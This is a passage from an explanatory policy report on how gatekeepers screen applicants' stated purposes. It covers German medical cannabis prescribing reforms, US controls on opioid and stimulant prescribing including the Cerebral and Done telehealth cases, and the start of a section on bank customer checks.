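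In a survey in Sanity Group's factsheet, 69.2 percent of cannabis users gave at least one health reason for using the drug. The most common was mental strain, at 49.6 percent, and 22.9 percent mentioned general wellbeing. The survey covered cannabis users rather than people with prescriptions, so it doesn't show how often platform customers use a medical reason as a pretext. But it suggests that many people who use cannabis partly for pleasure could fill in a medical questionnaire without lying. A doctor would then have to decide whether stress or poor sleep justifies the drug, and a questionnaire gives little basis for that decision.

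Linnemann also cites a study that found more hospital admissions for cannabis poisoning and psychosis after the 2024 reform and names stronger medical cannabis as a possible cause. The reform can't fully explain such problems, because the number of patients with mental disorders caused by cannabinoids has risen steadily since 2021, according to a government answer summarised in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Fehlentwicklung bei Medizinalcannabis und Cannabisblüten* (2026). Hospital admissions are evidence of harm, but they don't show that patients lied about their purpose, since a patient who honestly reported pain can also develop psychosis.

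The timing and size of the increase make it likely that many people gave pretexts, but they could be a quarter of private buyers or three quarters. The government's bill contains no count of private prescriptions and no data on the diagnoses behind them. A regulator could learn much more by checking the earlier medical records of a sample of platform customers, as Jugl and colleagues suggest for Florida.

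### A visit to the doctor and a ban on mail order

The cabinet approved the bill in October 2025. It would allow doctors to prescribe cannabis flower only after seeing the patient at the practice or on a home visit. They could issue repeat prescriptions remotely if someone at the same practice had prescribed flower to the patient in person within the past four quarters. Pharmacies could no longer sell flower by mail order, though their own couriers could still take it to patients who can't travel. Neither restriction would apply to cannabis extracts.

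A required visit would deter some people because it would take time and they would have to lie to a doctor in person. It would also let doctors examine patients and explain the risks, which the government considers necessary for a drug that has no regulatory approval for any specific illness. But required visits haven't stopped a few doctors in Florida and Michigan from approving thousands of patients, and German platforms could respond by opening their own medical practices or by sending customers to doctors who rarely refuse.

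The visit could also be harder for honest patients than for dishonest ones. A healthy recreational user can travel to a willing doctor in the next city, but someone in severe pain whose local doctors won't prescribe cannabis may not be able to. BPC's *Änderung des MedCanG* (2025), a lobbying entry by an association of cannabis companies, calls the planned rules partly disproportionate and says they conflict with secure supply and patient protection. The companies would lose sales under the bill, but their objection matches the experience of the patient who relied on telemedicine.

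Pharmacists have the opposite financial interest, since local pharmacies compete with mail-order ones. The Bundesapothekerkammer's *Medizinal-Cannabisgesetz* (2026) supports requiring the first meeting to be in person and banning mail order, and it asks for sanctions for violations. The bill is weak on sanctions. It would make it a crime to prescribe cannabis without medical justification, but its list of criminal offences doesn't include prescribing flower without a visit or sending it by mail order. A prosecutor could prove much more easily that a doctor never met a patient than that the patient didn't need the drug.

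Foreign prescriptions are a more serious gap. German pharmacies must treat a prescription from another EU country, the wider European Economic Area or Switzerland like a German one. The Bundesrat pointed out that German authorities cannot check whether a doctor abroad met the patient, and it asked the government to stop recognising such prescriptions for cannabis. The government refused because an EU directive requires it to recognise them, and replied that authorities need only check whether a prescription contains the required details. A platform with doctors abroad might therefore continue much as before, except that customers would have to collect the flower from a pharmacy or have the pharmacy's courier bring it. The mail-order ban would be harder to evade than the requirement to see a doctor in person, but it would only deter customers unwilling to take the extra trouble, whether or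 not they are ill.

The restrictions may also conflict with EU law. The government concedes that a ban on remote prescribing limits the freedom to provide services across borders, but argues that the risk of addiction justifies it. It also argues that the mail-order ban is equally strict for German and foreign pharmacies, because an international postal treaty already forbids sending narcotics by post and still classes cannabis flower as a narcotic. In October 2026, *MedCanG-Novelle* (Schäfer, 2026) reported on a legal article that finds both restrictions open to challenge.

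A member state that restricts trade to protect health must generally show that the restriction serves this aim and is no stricter than necessary. The government says its plan is milder than making cannabis flower a narcotic again or banning its prescription altogether. Cannabis SelbsthilfeNetzwerk objects that the rules would be stricter than those for other narcotics. The exemption for extracts, which can also contain THC, could make the plan look either carefully limited or inconsistent.

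### The end of insurance cover

While the bill waited in the Bundestag, the governing coalition changed the insurance rules through a separate law meant to hold down contributions. Apotheke Adhoc's *BStabG* reported on 29 July 2026 that the law had been published that day and that statutory insurers would stop covering cannabis flower the next day. The law gave flower patients no transition period, although it included one for homeopathy. For seriously ill patients, insurers still cover standardised extracts, dronabinol and nabilone, under conditions like those that applied to flower.

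Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aus für Blüten* (2026) presents the end of insurance cover for cannabis flowers as a way to prevent misuse, but the change was poorly suited to that purpose. Platform customers were already paying for themselves, so it made no difference to them. It took cover away from patients whose illness and earlier treatment had met the insurers' conditions, and whose prescriptions had barely increased while imports soared. Some of these patients may have exaggerated their symptoms, but no other group of buyers had passed a stricter check.

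Patrick Hollstein argues in a commentary for Apotheke Adhoc's *Cannabis* that the often dubious platforms are the ones that profit. This is plausible, because patients who want to stay on flower now have to buy it privately, and platforms make that easy. Nobody has shown how many patients have switched to platforms. There are at most about 63,000 patients in total, some of whom never used flower, so the platforms' gain is probably small compared with their existing business. The loss to a patient who can't afford private prescriptions may be large.

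The law is easier to defend on grounds of cost and medicine. It can save insurers money even if it stops no recreational users. Otto Quintus Russe of Goethe University, quoted in DeutschesApothekenPortal's *Referentenentwurf zum Medizinal-Cannabisgesetz*, considers flower a poor medicine because it isn't standardised and has little evidence behind it. A patient who does as well on an extract loses little by switching. But his objections apply equally to the private patients who can still order flower by post.

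The change also weakens the government's evidence. The best sign of pretext was the gap between imports and insured prescriptions for flower. Those prescriptions have now ended and some of the patients will buy privately, so the gap will grow even if no one else lies to get a prescription.

### The bill in late 2026

On 15 October 2026 the Bundestag corrected parts of the insurance law but left cannabis flower excluded, according to *Cannabisblüten* (weed.de, 2026), a press release from one of the platforms. The coalition was also planning to relax a requirement that patients try finished medicines before other cannabis products. *Cannabis-Erstverordnung* (König, 2026) reported that the requirement would apply only where a medicine is approved for the patient's illness, with no fixed six-month period.

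The bill on visits and mail order was still unfinished in November 2026, almost a year after the government sent it to the Bundestag on 3 December 2025. Linnemann, who took over the health ministry in the summer, urged the coalition parties in September to finish their talks. Apotheke Adhoc reported on 9 November that he was still seeking the mail-order ban. Private patients can still order cannabis flower online until the Bundestag acts.

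Later that month the newspaper Handelsblatt published an interview with Hendrik Streeck, the government's drug commissioner, that raised the possibility of pharmacies legally selling cannabis to recreational users. Streeck's office said the newspaper had misrepresented his position. Such sales would remove recreational users' main reason to invent an illness, but the government would have to accept pharmacies openly supplying the people it now wants to keep from buying there.

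## Opioid and stimulant prescribing in the United States

Doctors who prescribe opioids or stimulants without a medical reason risk prison, which doctors who certify patients for medical cannabis seldom do. A pharmacist must also agree to fill each prescription, and nearly every state records the controlled drugs its patients receive. States introduced these controls at different times, so researchers have been able to measure the effects of several controls.

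### A legitimate medical purpose

US law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule II holds the riskiest drugs that doctors may ordinarily prescribe, including the opioid oxycodone and the stimulant Adderall. Under the federal regulation *Purpose of issue of prescription* (eCFR), a prescription for a controlled drug is valid only if it serves "a legitimate medical purpose" and the practitioner who writes it is keeping to normal professional practice. The prescriber has the main responsibility, and the pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility".

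The rule concerns the doctor's purpose, not the patient's. If a patient invents back pain and a careful doctor believes it, the patient has used a pretext and probably broken the law, but the doctor hasn't. If the doctor sees through the story and writes the prescription anyway, the doctor has committed a crime too. Prosecutors therefore have to show what the doctor was thinking.

In *Ruan v. United States*, the Supreme Court decided what prosecutors must prove to convict a doctor of unlawful prescribing. The case combined the appeals of two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, whom juries had convicted of that crime. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, the appeals court in Ruan's case had allowed the government to show either that Ruan knew a prescription had no legitimate purpose or that the prescription was objectively inconsistent with usual medical practice. Under the second standard,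 a jury could convict a doctor who sincerely believed in an unorthodox treatment.

The Supreme Court closed that route on 27 June 2022. The drug law makes it a crime to "knowingly or intentionally" distribute a controlled drug "except as authorized". The Court held that "knowingly or intentionally" applies to the lack of authorisation as well as to the distribution. NAAG's *Ruan v. United States, 20-1410* (2022), a summary for state attorneys general, explains that a doctor must first produce evidence that the prescription was authorised. The government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorised or intended it to be. All nine justices agreed to set aside the lower courts' judgments, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ruan v. United States*, but only six joined the main opinion. Justice Alito would have made authorisation a defence for the doctor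 to prove.

The opinion lets prosecutors rely on circumstantial evidence, so they don't need a confession. The further a doctor strays from normal practice, the less likely a jury is to believe that the doctor thought the prescribing was proper. Tschantz and colleagues proposed a similar method for auditing hospital records, in which conduct can rule out a stated purpose but can't prove one. A doctor who signs prescriptions for strangers without opening their files has no believable medical purpose, but the case is much harder when a doctor examines patients properly and then prescribes very high doses.

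SCOTUSblog's analysis welcomed the *Ruan* decision because a looser standard could have discouraged doctors from treating pain. In a law review article, *Ruan v. United States*, Dineen Gillespie calls the decision narrow but important because it limits how far federal law enforcement can intrude on medical care. The decision also shields some bad gatekeepers from criminal prosecution. A doctor who honestly but carelessly believes every patient is no better at screening than a corrupt one, and after *Ruan* only the licensing board or a civil court may be able to act.

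Gilbert and Palmer (2022), in *Good Doc, Bad Doc*, noted that the ruling has implications for pharmacists too. The government can also sue pharmacies in civil court, where it doesn't have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Gunn (2026), in *CVS to pay $315M after settlement in DOJ lawsuit over controlled prescriptions*, reported that CVS agreed in October 2026 to pay $315 million to settle allegations that it had illegally filled thousands of opioid prescriptions and billed Medicare and other public programmes for them. A settlement that large gives a pharmacy chain a strong reason to question prescriptions, including some legitimate ones.

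A pharmacy can also be a front, so the wholesalers that supply it have to check its purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice described the warning signs in a case against one opioid supplier, Atlantic Biologicals. Customers had to order a certain proportion of uncontrolled drugs, which would make them look like ordinary pharmacies. Some ordered a narrow range of these drugs in exactly the quantities needed to meet the ratio. Others sent photographs of their premises that showed barred windows and nothing for sale. The ratio was meant as evidence of a real business, but any customer who knew it could meet it by buying enough uncontrolled drugs.

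### Florida's cash clinics

Around 2010, Florida had hundreds of pain clinics. Many took cash, examined patients briefly and sold them oxycodone on the spot. People drove there from Kentucky, Ohio and other states. *Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014) reports that in 2010, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone directly from their offices were in Florida.

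Because these clinics dispensed the drugs themselves, no independent pharmacist saw the prescription. Florida also had no working database to show a clinic what its patients had bought elsewhere. Some clinics asked for a scan of the patient's spine, but scans show worn discs in many people who feel no pain, so a patient could easily have a genuine scan and still be lying about the pain.

Florida made pain clinics register in 2010 and restricted who could own them. Police raided clinics across the state in February 2011, and a law that took effect that July barred doctors from dispensing most Schedule II and III drugs from their offices. Pharmacies began reporting to a state database that autumn, though doctors didn't have to consult it.

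By 2013 none of the country's 100 biggest office dispensers of oxycodone was in Florida. Johnson and colleagues found that the state's overdose deaths fell 17 percent, from 3,201 in 2010 to 2,666 in 2012, and that the death rate from oxycodone fell by about half. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show that the crackdown caused the entire decline, because in August 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a popular brand of oxycodone, replaced it nationwide with a version that was harder to crush and inject.

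Comparisons with other states deal with most of that problem. Kennedy-Hendricks, Richey and colleagues (2016), in *Opioid Overdose Deaths and Florida's Crackdown on Pill Mills*, compared Florida with North Carolina and estimated that the crackdown prevented about 1,029 deaths from prescription opioids in 34 months. Rutkow, Chang and colleagues (2015) compared pharmacy records in Florida and Georgia and found a much smaller change. A year after the new laws, Florida's pharmacies were filling 1.4 percent fewer opioid prescriptions than expected, and total opioid volume was down 2.5 percent.

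The two results are compatible. Pharmacy records leave out the drugs that clinics sold on site, where the law had its most direct effect. Most opioid prescriptions also came from ordinary doctors, who had no reason to change. In another study of the same two states, Chang and colleagues (2016) classed 4 percent of Florida's prescribers as high-risk. These prescribers accounted for 67 percent of the opioid volume, a concentration much like that among cannabis certifiers. Their prescribing fell substantially compared with that of similar doctors in Georgia, while other doctors' prescribing showed no significant relative fall.

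The controls mostly affected the suspicious group, as a gatekeeper would hope. Colorado had less success when it referred its five busiest cannabis doctors to the medical board, because other doctors took over their patients. Florida probably did better partly because it banned the clinics' business model as well as pursuing particular doctors. A new clinic could still find a willing prescriber, but it could no longer sell the pills itself.

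### What a monitoring database shows the doctor

Suppose a patient gets 90 oxycodone tablets for back pain on a Monday. The pharmacy sends a record to the state's prescription drug monitoring programme, a database of controlled drugs dispensed. The record lists the patient, drug, quantity, date, prescriber and pharmacy. On Thursday the patient sees a second doctor about the same back pain and says nobody has treated it. The doctor or an assistant searches the database by the patient's name and date of birth and finds the record of Monday's tablets.

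The doctor can then refuse, call the first doctor, offer treatment for addiction or prescribe anyway. The database lets the doctor check one part of the patient's story, the treatment history, against evidence the patient doesn't control. It can't show whether the patient's back hurts, and it doesn't help against someone who goes to a single doctor, tells a convincing story and sells the tablets.

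The database also records the drugs patients receive but not the requests doctors refuse, so a liar can keep trying new doctors until one says yes. It only makes a second success harder. This is a big improvement for a drug that people need to obtain repeatedly, but it would come too late if one approval were enough to do serious harm.

Early databases did little to curb even repeat prescriptions, because hardly anyone looked at them. Some states limited which practitioners could log in. NBER's *Do Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce the Misuse of Opioids?* reports that even in states without such limits, only a small share of practitioners used the system to look up patients.

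### States that required doctors to look

From about 2007, some states began to require the check. Buchmueller and Carey (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, compared these states with those that only offered a database, using 2007 to 2013 records from Medicare's drug plans, which cover mainly older and disabled Americans. To cancel out national trends, they took the change in a state after it introduced a requirement and subtracted the change over the same period in states without one.

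Nobody records why a patient wanted an opioid, so Buchmueller and Carey's study had to use patterns that suggest misuse. The patterns listed in its online appendix include daily doses equivalent to at least 120 milligrams of morphine, overlapping prescriptions, and getting opioids from five or more prescribers or pharmacies. The evidence on doses and overlaps came from ten states, and the evidence on multiple prescribers came from eight of those states.

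Prescription databases had no effect where doctors could ignore them. Where doctors had to check them, the share of patients with five or more prescribers fell by about 8 percent, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15 percent. These groups were small and probably included some honest patients, since a cancer patient who sees several specialists can look just like someone collecting pills from several doctors.

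*Mandatory Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Drug Abuse* reached the same conclusion using more direct measures of harm, namely deaths and admissions for addiction treatment. It found that setting up a state database alone had no substantial effect, but requiring doctors to use it significantly reduced abuse. The effect was generally strongest among people aged 18 to 24, whom Medicare data hardly cover.

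The scope of the requirement also matters. Ukert and Polsky (2023) studied working-age people with commercial insurance from 2010 to 2014 and found that only the broadest mandates reduced opioid prescribing after a visit to an emergency department. A narrow mandate may require a check only in some clinics, or only when the doctor already suspects something, which is when the doctor least needs the database.

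Other researchers found that opioid use fell but couldn't tell which patients were using less. The University of Kentucky reported in *Health Policy Researcher Finds Drug Monitoring Reduces Opioid Prescriptions, Medicaid Costs* (2017) that Hefei Wen's study of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, linked state mandates to a fall of as much as 10 percent in opioid prescriptions. In *Effects of Opioid-Related Policies on Opioid Utilization*, Neumark and Savych found declines among injured workers. A fall in the total could mean that doctors had turned away people with false claims or had become less willing to treat anyone.

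### Information or nuisance in Kentucky

From July 2012, Kentucky required doctors to register with the state's prescription database and search it before prescribing controlled drugs. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2024), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, point out that such a law can work both by giving the doctor information about the patient and by taking up the doctor's time. Kentucky's law offers a way to tell these two effects apart.

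Patients who have never taken opioids help to separate the effect of the information in the database from the effect of the hassle of searching it. The database shows no past opioid prescriptions for these patients, so if doctors prescribe less to them after the law, the likely reason is the hassle. Alpert and colleagues found that prescribing fell for all groups of patients, including this one. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the hassle accounted for most of the total reduction.

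Information about applicants lowers the approval rate of dishonest ones and leaves that of honest ones about the same, while the hassle of checking lowers both. If a gate approves 60 percent of dishonest applicants and 95 percent of honest ones, and hassle cuts each rate by a tenth, the dishonest share of those approved doesn't change. Fewer dishonest applicants get in, but many honest ones lose out, and the stated purpose is no more informative than before.

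Kentucky's law also tightened the rules for pain clinics, so doctors may have been worried about prosecution as well as time. Buchmueller, Carey and Meille, in *How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients?*, compared Kentucky with neighbouring Indiana and found that as many as 40 percent of the doctors who had prescribed few opioids stopped altogether, apparently to avoid the paperwork. Doctors who continued cut back most for patients with several prescribers, which suggests that they were reading the records, though they also cut back noticeably for patients with only one prescriber.

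If doctors were prescribing too many opioids to honest patients, a little hassle with each prescription may have done those patients good. But that is an argument about how much of the drug people should take, and it would apply even if nobody lied.

### Prescriptions in triplicate

Triplicate prescription forms, an older and cruder control, may have had a larger effect than any database. In 1996, when Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to use them for Schedule II prescriptions. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to the state.

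*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans, Lieber and Powell, 2022) found Purdue documents showing that the company expected doctors in states that required triplicate prescription forms to resist OxyContin, and so planned to market it less there. In the years after the launch, OxyContin distribution per person in the triplicate states was about half that in other states. Overdose deaths followed similar trends in both groups of states before 1996, then grew much more slowly in the triplicate states. The study estimates that the other states would have had 36 percent fewer overdose deaths on average between 1996 and 2017 if they had used triplicate forms.

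The gap lasted long after the five states had given up the paper forms, so officials reading the third copy were probably not catching many liars. The forms were a nuisance, reminded doctors that the state might be watching, and kept a drug company's sales force away. Five states are a small group, and they include some of the largest in the country, so something else about them could explain part of the gap. But the company's own plans are unusually good evidence that the forms mattered.

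A control on the gatekeeper can therefore work even if no one gets better at judging applicants. The forms made approval slightly harder, so fewer patients started on a dangerous drug and fewer later had a reason to lie to get more.

### Heroin, and patients in pain

Tighter control came too late for people who were already dependent. When a harder-to-crush version of OxyContin replaced the original in August 2010, many people who had been misusing the original switched to heroin. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths began to rise the following month, and rose more in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. It estimated that for each prescription opioid death the change prevented, there was one additional heroin death.

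Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They compared states by their rates of OxyContin misuse before 2010 and found that heroin deaths later rose more where misuse had been higher. Both studies are about a change in the pill, which didn't depend on judging anyone's purpose. Closing a clinic or refusing a prescription could also push a dependent person towards heroin, but the net effect may differ. In Florida, total overdose deaths fell in the two years after 2010, although heroin deaths rose.

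The benefit of a refusal therefore depends on what the refused person does next. Someone who switches from five doctors to a street dealer looks like a success in a prescription monitoring database, because they no longer appear in its records.

Tighter prescribing also harmed honest patients. In 2016 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to avoid, or carefully justify, daily opioid doses equivalent to 90 milligrams of morphine or more. Insurers, pharmacies and some states treated 90 milligrams as a limit, and doctors cut the doses of patients who had taken more for years. By 2019 the Food and Drug Administration was warning that sudden cuts had led to withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide.

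*Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021) followed 113,618 patients who had been on stable, fairly high doses for a year. Those whose doses were later reduced had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 patients a year, compared with 5.5 among the others. They also had 7.6 mental health crises, such as depression or suicide attempts, per 100 patients a year, compared with 3.3. Doctors may have cut doses for patients who were already getting worse, which would exaggerate these differences. The researchers could adjust for this only partly, but the cuts still seem unlikely to have been harmless.

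Dose limits appeal to nervous prescribers because they are easy to follow and to defend afterwards. Doctors may be investigated for prescribing to a patient who lied, but seldom for cutting off a patient in pain. Mistakes that harm honest patients are also harder to count, because no database records untreated pain.

### How Cerebral pushed its prescribers to approve

Telehealth companies faced the opposite incentive. Cerebral, an online mental health company, began treating attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in February 2021. Adults with ADHD often take stimulants, which students and others also want to help them stay awake or concentrate. No blood test or scan can diagnose ADHD, so prescribers rely heavily on what patients tell them.

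In an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2024), Cerebral admitted that its chief executive wanted 95 percent of first visits by patients on medication plans to end with a prescription of some kind. Patients paid a monthly subscription, and he believed that those who got a prescription would stay longer. The company also admitted that the 95 percent target had no basis in medical research and that it hadn't consulted the psychiatrists and psychologists on its advisory board. First visits lasted 30 minutes. If more than 20 percent of a prescriber's new patients left without a prescription, a supervisor was supposed to ask why.

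The company seems to have missed this target. The share of first visits that ended with a prescription fell from about 95 percent in January 2021 to 83 percent in December, and it didn't rise again afterwards. Some clinicians objected that the company was pressuring them to prescribe. Only two supervisors ever earned a bonus for raising the rate, and each received $1,500.

A second campaign worked better because it focused on individual patients. In November 2021, 52.7 percent of 2,128 patients with ADHD and no other condition had received a stimulant. Cerebral set out to raise this to 70 percent within two months and eventually to "near 100%". It emailed more than 500 clinicians about more than 1,700 patients and asked them to consider changing the treatment, or to amend the diagnosis to better justify the treatment. The company calculated that in one month, 240 of 800 such patients got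 medication they wouldn't otherwise have had.

Cerebral had a medical argument for its target of prescribing stimulants to nearly 100 percent of patients diagnosed with ADHD. Stimulants are generally the first treatment for adults with ADHD, so a doctor who withholds them from someone with a sound diagnosis may be making a mistake. But the argument depends on the diagnosis being sound, and some of Cerebral's own clinicians told the company that they saw many patients who might not have ADHD and that they were "solely dependent on what the patient is telling us". Under the target, a patient who convinced a clinician that they had ADHD was almost guaranteed to get the drug.

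Cerebral's pay scheme distorted the one independent check, a search of the state monitoring database. Most clinicians earned $35 to $45 a visit. Cerebral paid them another $10 for searching the database each time they prescribed or refilled a stimulant for ADHD, and nothing for searches on other patients. The search was meant to catch people who were misusing drugs, but clinicians received the extra money, more than a fifth of the visit fee, only if they prescribed the stimulant. Nurses who covered for absent colleagues got $10 for an ordinary prescription and $25 for a controlled drug.

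Until 2022, a Cerebral patient whose prescriber refused a controlled drug could also ask the company for a different prescriber. At least one person whom Cerebral had flagged for misusing stimulants got them from several of its prescribers, and more than 2,000 patient addresses appeared in duplicate. Cerebral's own systems held all the refusals and approvals, so it could have seen both, unlike a doctor searching a state database.

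Cerebral's board dismissed the chief executive in May 2022, and the company stopped prescribing controlled drugs that October. Under the 2024 agreement, it forfeited $3.65 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million*. Prosecutors deferred a further $2.9 million fine because the company couldn't afford it, and agreed not to charge the company if it kept to the terms.

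### Prison sentences at Done

Done Global, a California company with a similar subscription, went much further. In November 2025 a San Francisco jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its former clinical president, David Brody, of distributing controlled drugs, conspiring to distribute them and conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted the founder of conspiring to obstruct justice. Fierce Healthcare's *Founder of telehealth startup Done sentenced to six years in prison* reported that on 7 July 2026 Judge Charles Breyer sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1 million.

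*Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (IRS, 2026), the government's account of the trial evidence, describes a scheme that distributed more than 37 million Adderall pills. The company capped first visits at half the length of a typical examination and pressed clinicians to prescribe even when they didn't believe the patient had ADHD. It fired or refused to hire those who wouldn't take part. After the first visit, software generated refill requests for clinicians to sign, and some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Clinicians continued to authorise refills for patients in psychiatric hospitals and for some who had died.

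| | Cerebral | Done |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | 30 minutes | Half the typical length |
| Pay | $35 to $45 a visit, plus $10 when prescribing a stimulant for ADHD | Up to $60,000 a month for signing a prescription every 30 seconds |
| Pressure to approve | Targets, emails and warnings | Dismissal, and no right to discharge patients |
| After the first visit | Follow-up appointments required | Automatic refill requests |
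| Result | Agreement without prosecution, $3.65 million forfeited | Executives in prison, company under indictment |

Brody alone prescribed 394,324 pills, about 60 per person, to 6,559 people whom he had never evaluated and whose records he had never read. He could approve a refill in 30 seconds, and no stated purpose, true or false, could have changed his decision.

Not all of these patients were lying. Done spent over $40 million on social media advertising that, according to prosecutors, persuaded people they had ADHD when they had another condition or were just inattentive. Someone who believed the advertising and asked for treatment gave a purpose that was sincere but mistaken. The convictions are strong evidence of bad gatekeeping but only weak evidence about patients' honesty, because neither case produced an estimate of how many patients had invented their symptoms.

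The company also lied to insurers and pharmacies. It told insurers that it followed the standard diagnostic criteria, tested patients' urine and had tried other drugs first. When national pharmacy chains began to block its prescriptions, it falsely claimed to have strong safeguards. The pharmacists' corresponding responsibility had worked to some extent, since the chains noticed the pattern before any court did. But the chains blocked the company by name, and the founder set up a second business under a new name to get around the block.

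The case also shows how prosecutors can meet the standard in *Ruan*. *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking*, by the law firm AGG, describes it as the first case to charge telehealth executives with drug trafficking because of how they designed and ran their platform. The firm warns other companies that subscriptions, automatic refills, short visits and pay tied to volume can all serve as evidence of intent. There may be little evidence of a single doctor's state of mind, but a company that writes down its incentives and then ignores its clinicians' warnings creates a record of what it knew. Brody told one worried prescriber to give patients stimulants "no matter what and not worry about going to jail".

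In December 2025 a grand jury indicted the digital health company Done and a medical practice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme* alleges that they took in more than $100 million, which no court has yet tested. The announcement also referred patients to a June 2024 CDC advisory, issued after an earlier action, which warned that people who suddenly lost their stimulants could face a higher risk of injury and overdose. Some of Done's patients did have ADHD, and they lost their prescriber too.

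### The new rule on remote prescribing

Both companies grew under an emergency exception to the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, which generally requires a doctor to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. Congress named the act after an 18-year-old who died from an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid. He had bought it from an online pharmacy with a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) relaxed the requirement in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and then extended the exception four times (DEA, 2026).

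DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), a permanent rule that takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets doctors with a special registration continue to prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never met in person. One type of registration covers Schedules III to V. An advanced type adds Schedule II, which includes stimulants, and is open only to seven specialties, among them psychiatry, paediatrics and neurology. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants in psychiatry can also qualify, according to Kuntz's *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (2026). A separate registration for each state where the doctor has patients costs $55.

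The rule thus requires checks on the doctor's qualifications but leaves the doctor to judge the patient's purpose. It also requires the doctor to search for earlier prescriptions in the databases of the patient's state, the doctor's own state, any state that shares data with either, and any other state where the patient might plausibly fill the prescription. The DEA had proposed a nationwide search but concluded that it was not feasible. Given the evidence from the states, mandatory searches should make it harder to get stimulants from several doctors at once, but they will not stop a patient who deceives only one doctor.

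The DEA dropped three other proposals after receiving 6,475 comments. One would have stopped doctors from issuing more than half of their Schedule II prescriptions remotely. Another would have required doctor and patient to be in the same state for such prescriptions. Neither has much to do with honesty, and both could have cut off rural patients with few psychiatrists nearby. Telehealth lobbyists say parts of the final rule could still restrict access (Vaidya, 2026, *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*).

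Dropping the third proposal, a registration for telehealth platforms, is a more serious loss. At Cerebral and Done, executives set the targets, the pay and the length of visits, but the new rule registers only clinicians. A psychiatrist with a clean record can meet every condition in the rule and still have ten minutes per patient and a manager who counts how often they refuse to prescribe. The DEA says only that it isn't pursuing the platform registration "at this time".

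Reports on these prescriptions might reveal such a platform, but pharmacies don't have to start filing them until January 2028, and doctors don't have to until January 2032. The old exception runs until 15 August 2027, and doctors who apply for a registration by then may keep prescribing by video while they wait for an answer.

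## Customer checks by banks and company registries

Banks are much better placed than doctors to catch a false purpose. A bank sees every payment through an account and can compare it with what the customer said the account was for, while a doctor who prescribes Adderall rarely learns what the patient does with the pills. Nearly every country now requires banks to check their customers, mainly to prevent money laundering, in which criminals move the proceeds of crime to make them look like lawful income. But experiments and a large criminal case suggest that many banks make little use of their advantage.

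### The four parts of a customer check

In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, sets the rules. Its *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) divides the check into four parts. Suppose a couple set up a company to run a bakery and want a bank account for it.

| Part of the check | What the bank needs to know | Typical evidence |
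|---|---|---|
| Identity | Does the company exist, and who is opening the account? | Registration papers, passports |
| Real owner | Which people own or control the company? | The customer's statement, sometimes a company register |
| Nature and purpose | What does the business do, and what payments will it make? | The customer's description |
| Monitoring | Do the payments fit that description? | The bank's own records |

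The third part is a stated purpose, more detailed than most gatekeepers collect. NCUA's *Customer Due Diligence Overview*, a text for American examiners, explains that a bank may need to understand which types of transactions a customer is likely to make, to help it recognize suspicious ones. The couple might say they expect $20,000 a month in sales and will pay four employees and a flour supplier. If the account receives $400,000 the next month and most of it goes abroad, their description either was false or is out of date. The bank can ask them to explain and can report them to the authorities.

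Payments can contradict a customer's stated purpose but can't prove it, which is the same point Tschantz and colleagues make about hospital records. If a bakery adds $2,000 of drug money to its monthly sales, its accounts still look like those of an ordinary bakery. A launderer can also choose a business for which almost any payment would be normal, such as consulting. Real consultants receive irregular sums from foreign clients for work that leaves nothing to inspect.

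American rules leave most of the detail to the banks. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) restates the duties to understand the customer's purpose and to monitor the account. But Mondaq's *FinCEN issues new FAQ on CDD requirements for covered financial institutions* notes that banks need to collect only the information required for the risk profile, the monitoring and the ownership check. They also have no fixed schedule for updating it, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Customer Due Diligence*. The bakery therefore avoids a yearly questionnaire, but its bank may be comparing this month's payments with a description from many years ago. The bank still has more to compare than a seller of personal data or synthetic DNA, who may see nothing of the customer's work after delivery.

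### An experiment with shell companies

Finding the real owner is hardest when the customer is a shell company, which has a legal identity but no real business. Most shell companies are legal and harmless, such as one a family uses to hold property. But a shell company is useful to criminals when nobody can trace it to a person. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group that rich countries have dominated, therefore sets international standards that require authorities to be able to find the real owner. In practice, this job often falls to corporate service providers, the firms that form companies for clients.

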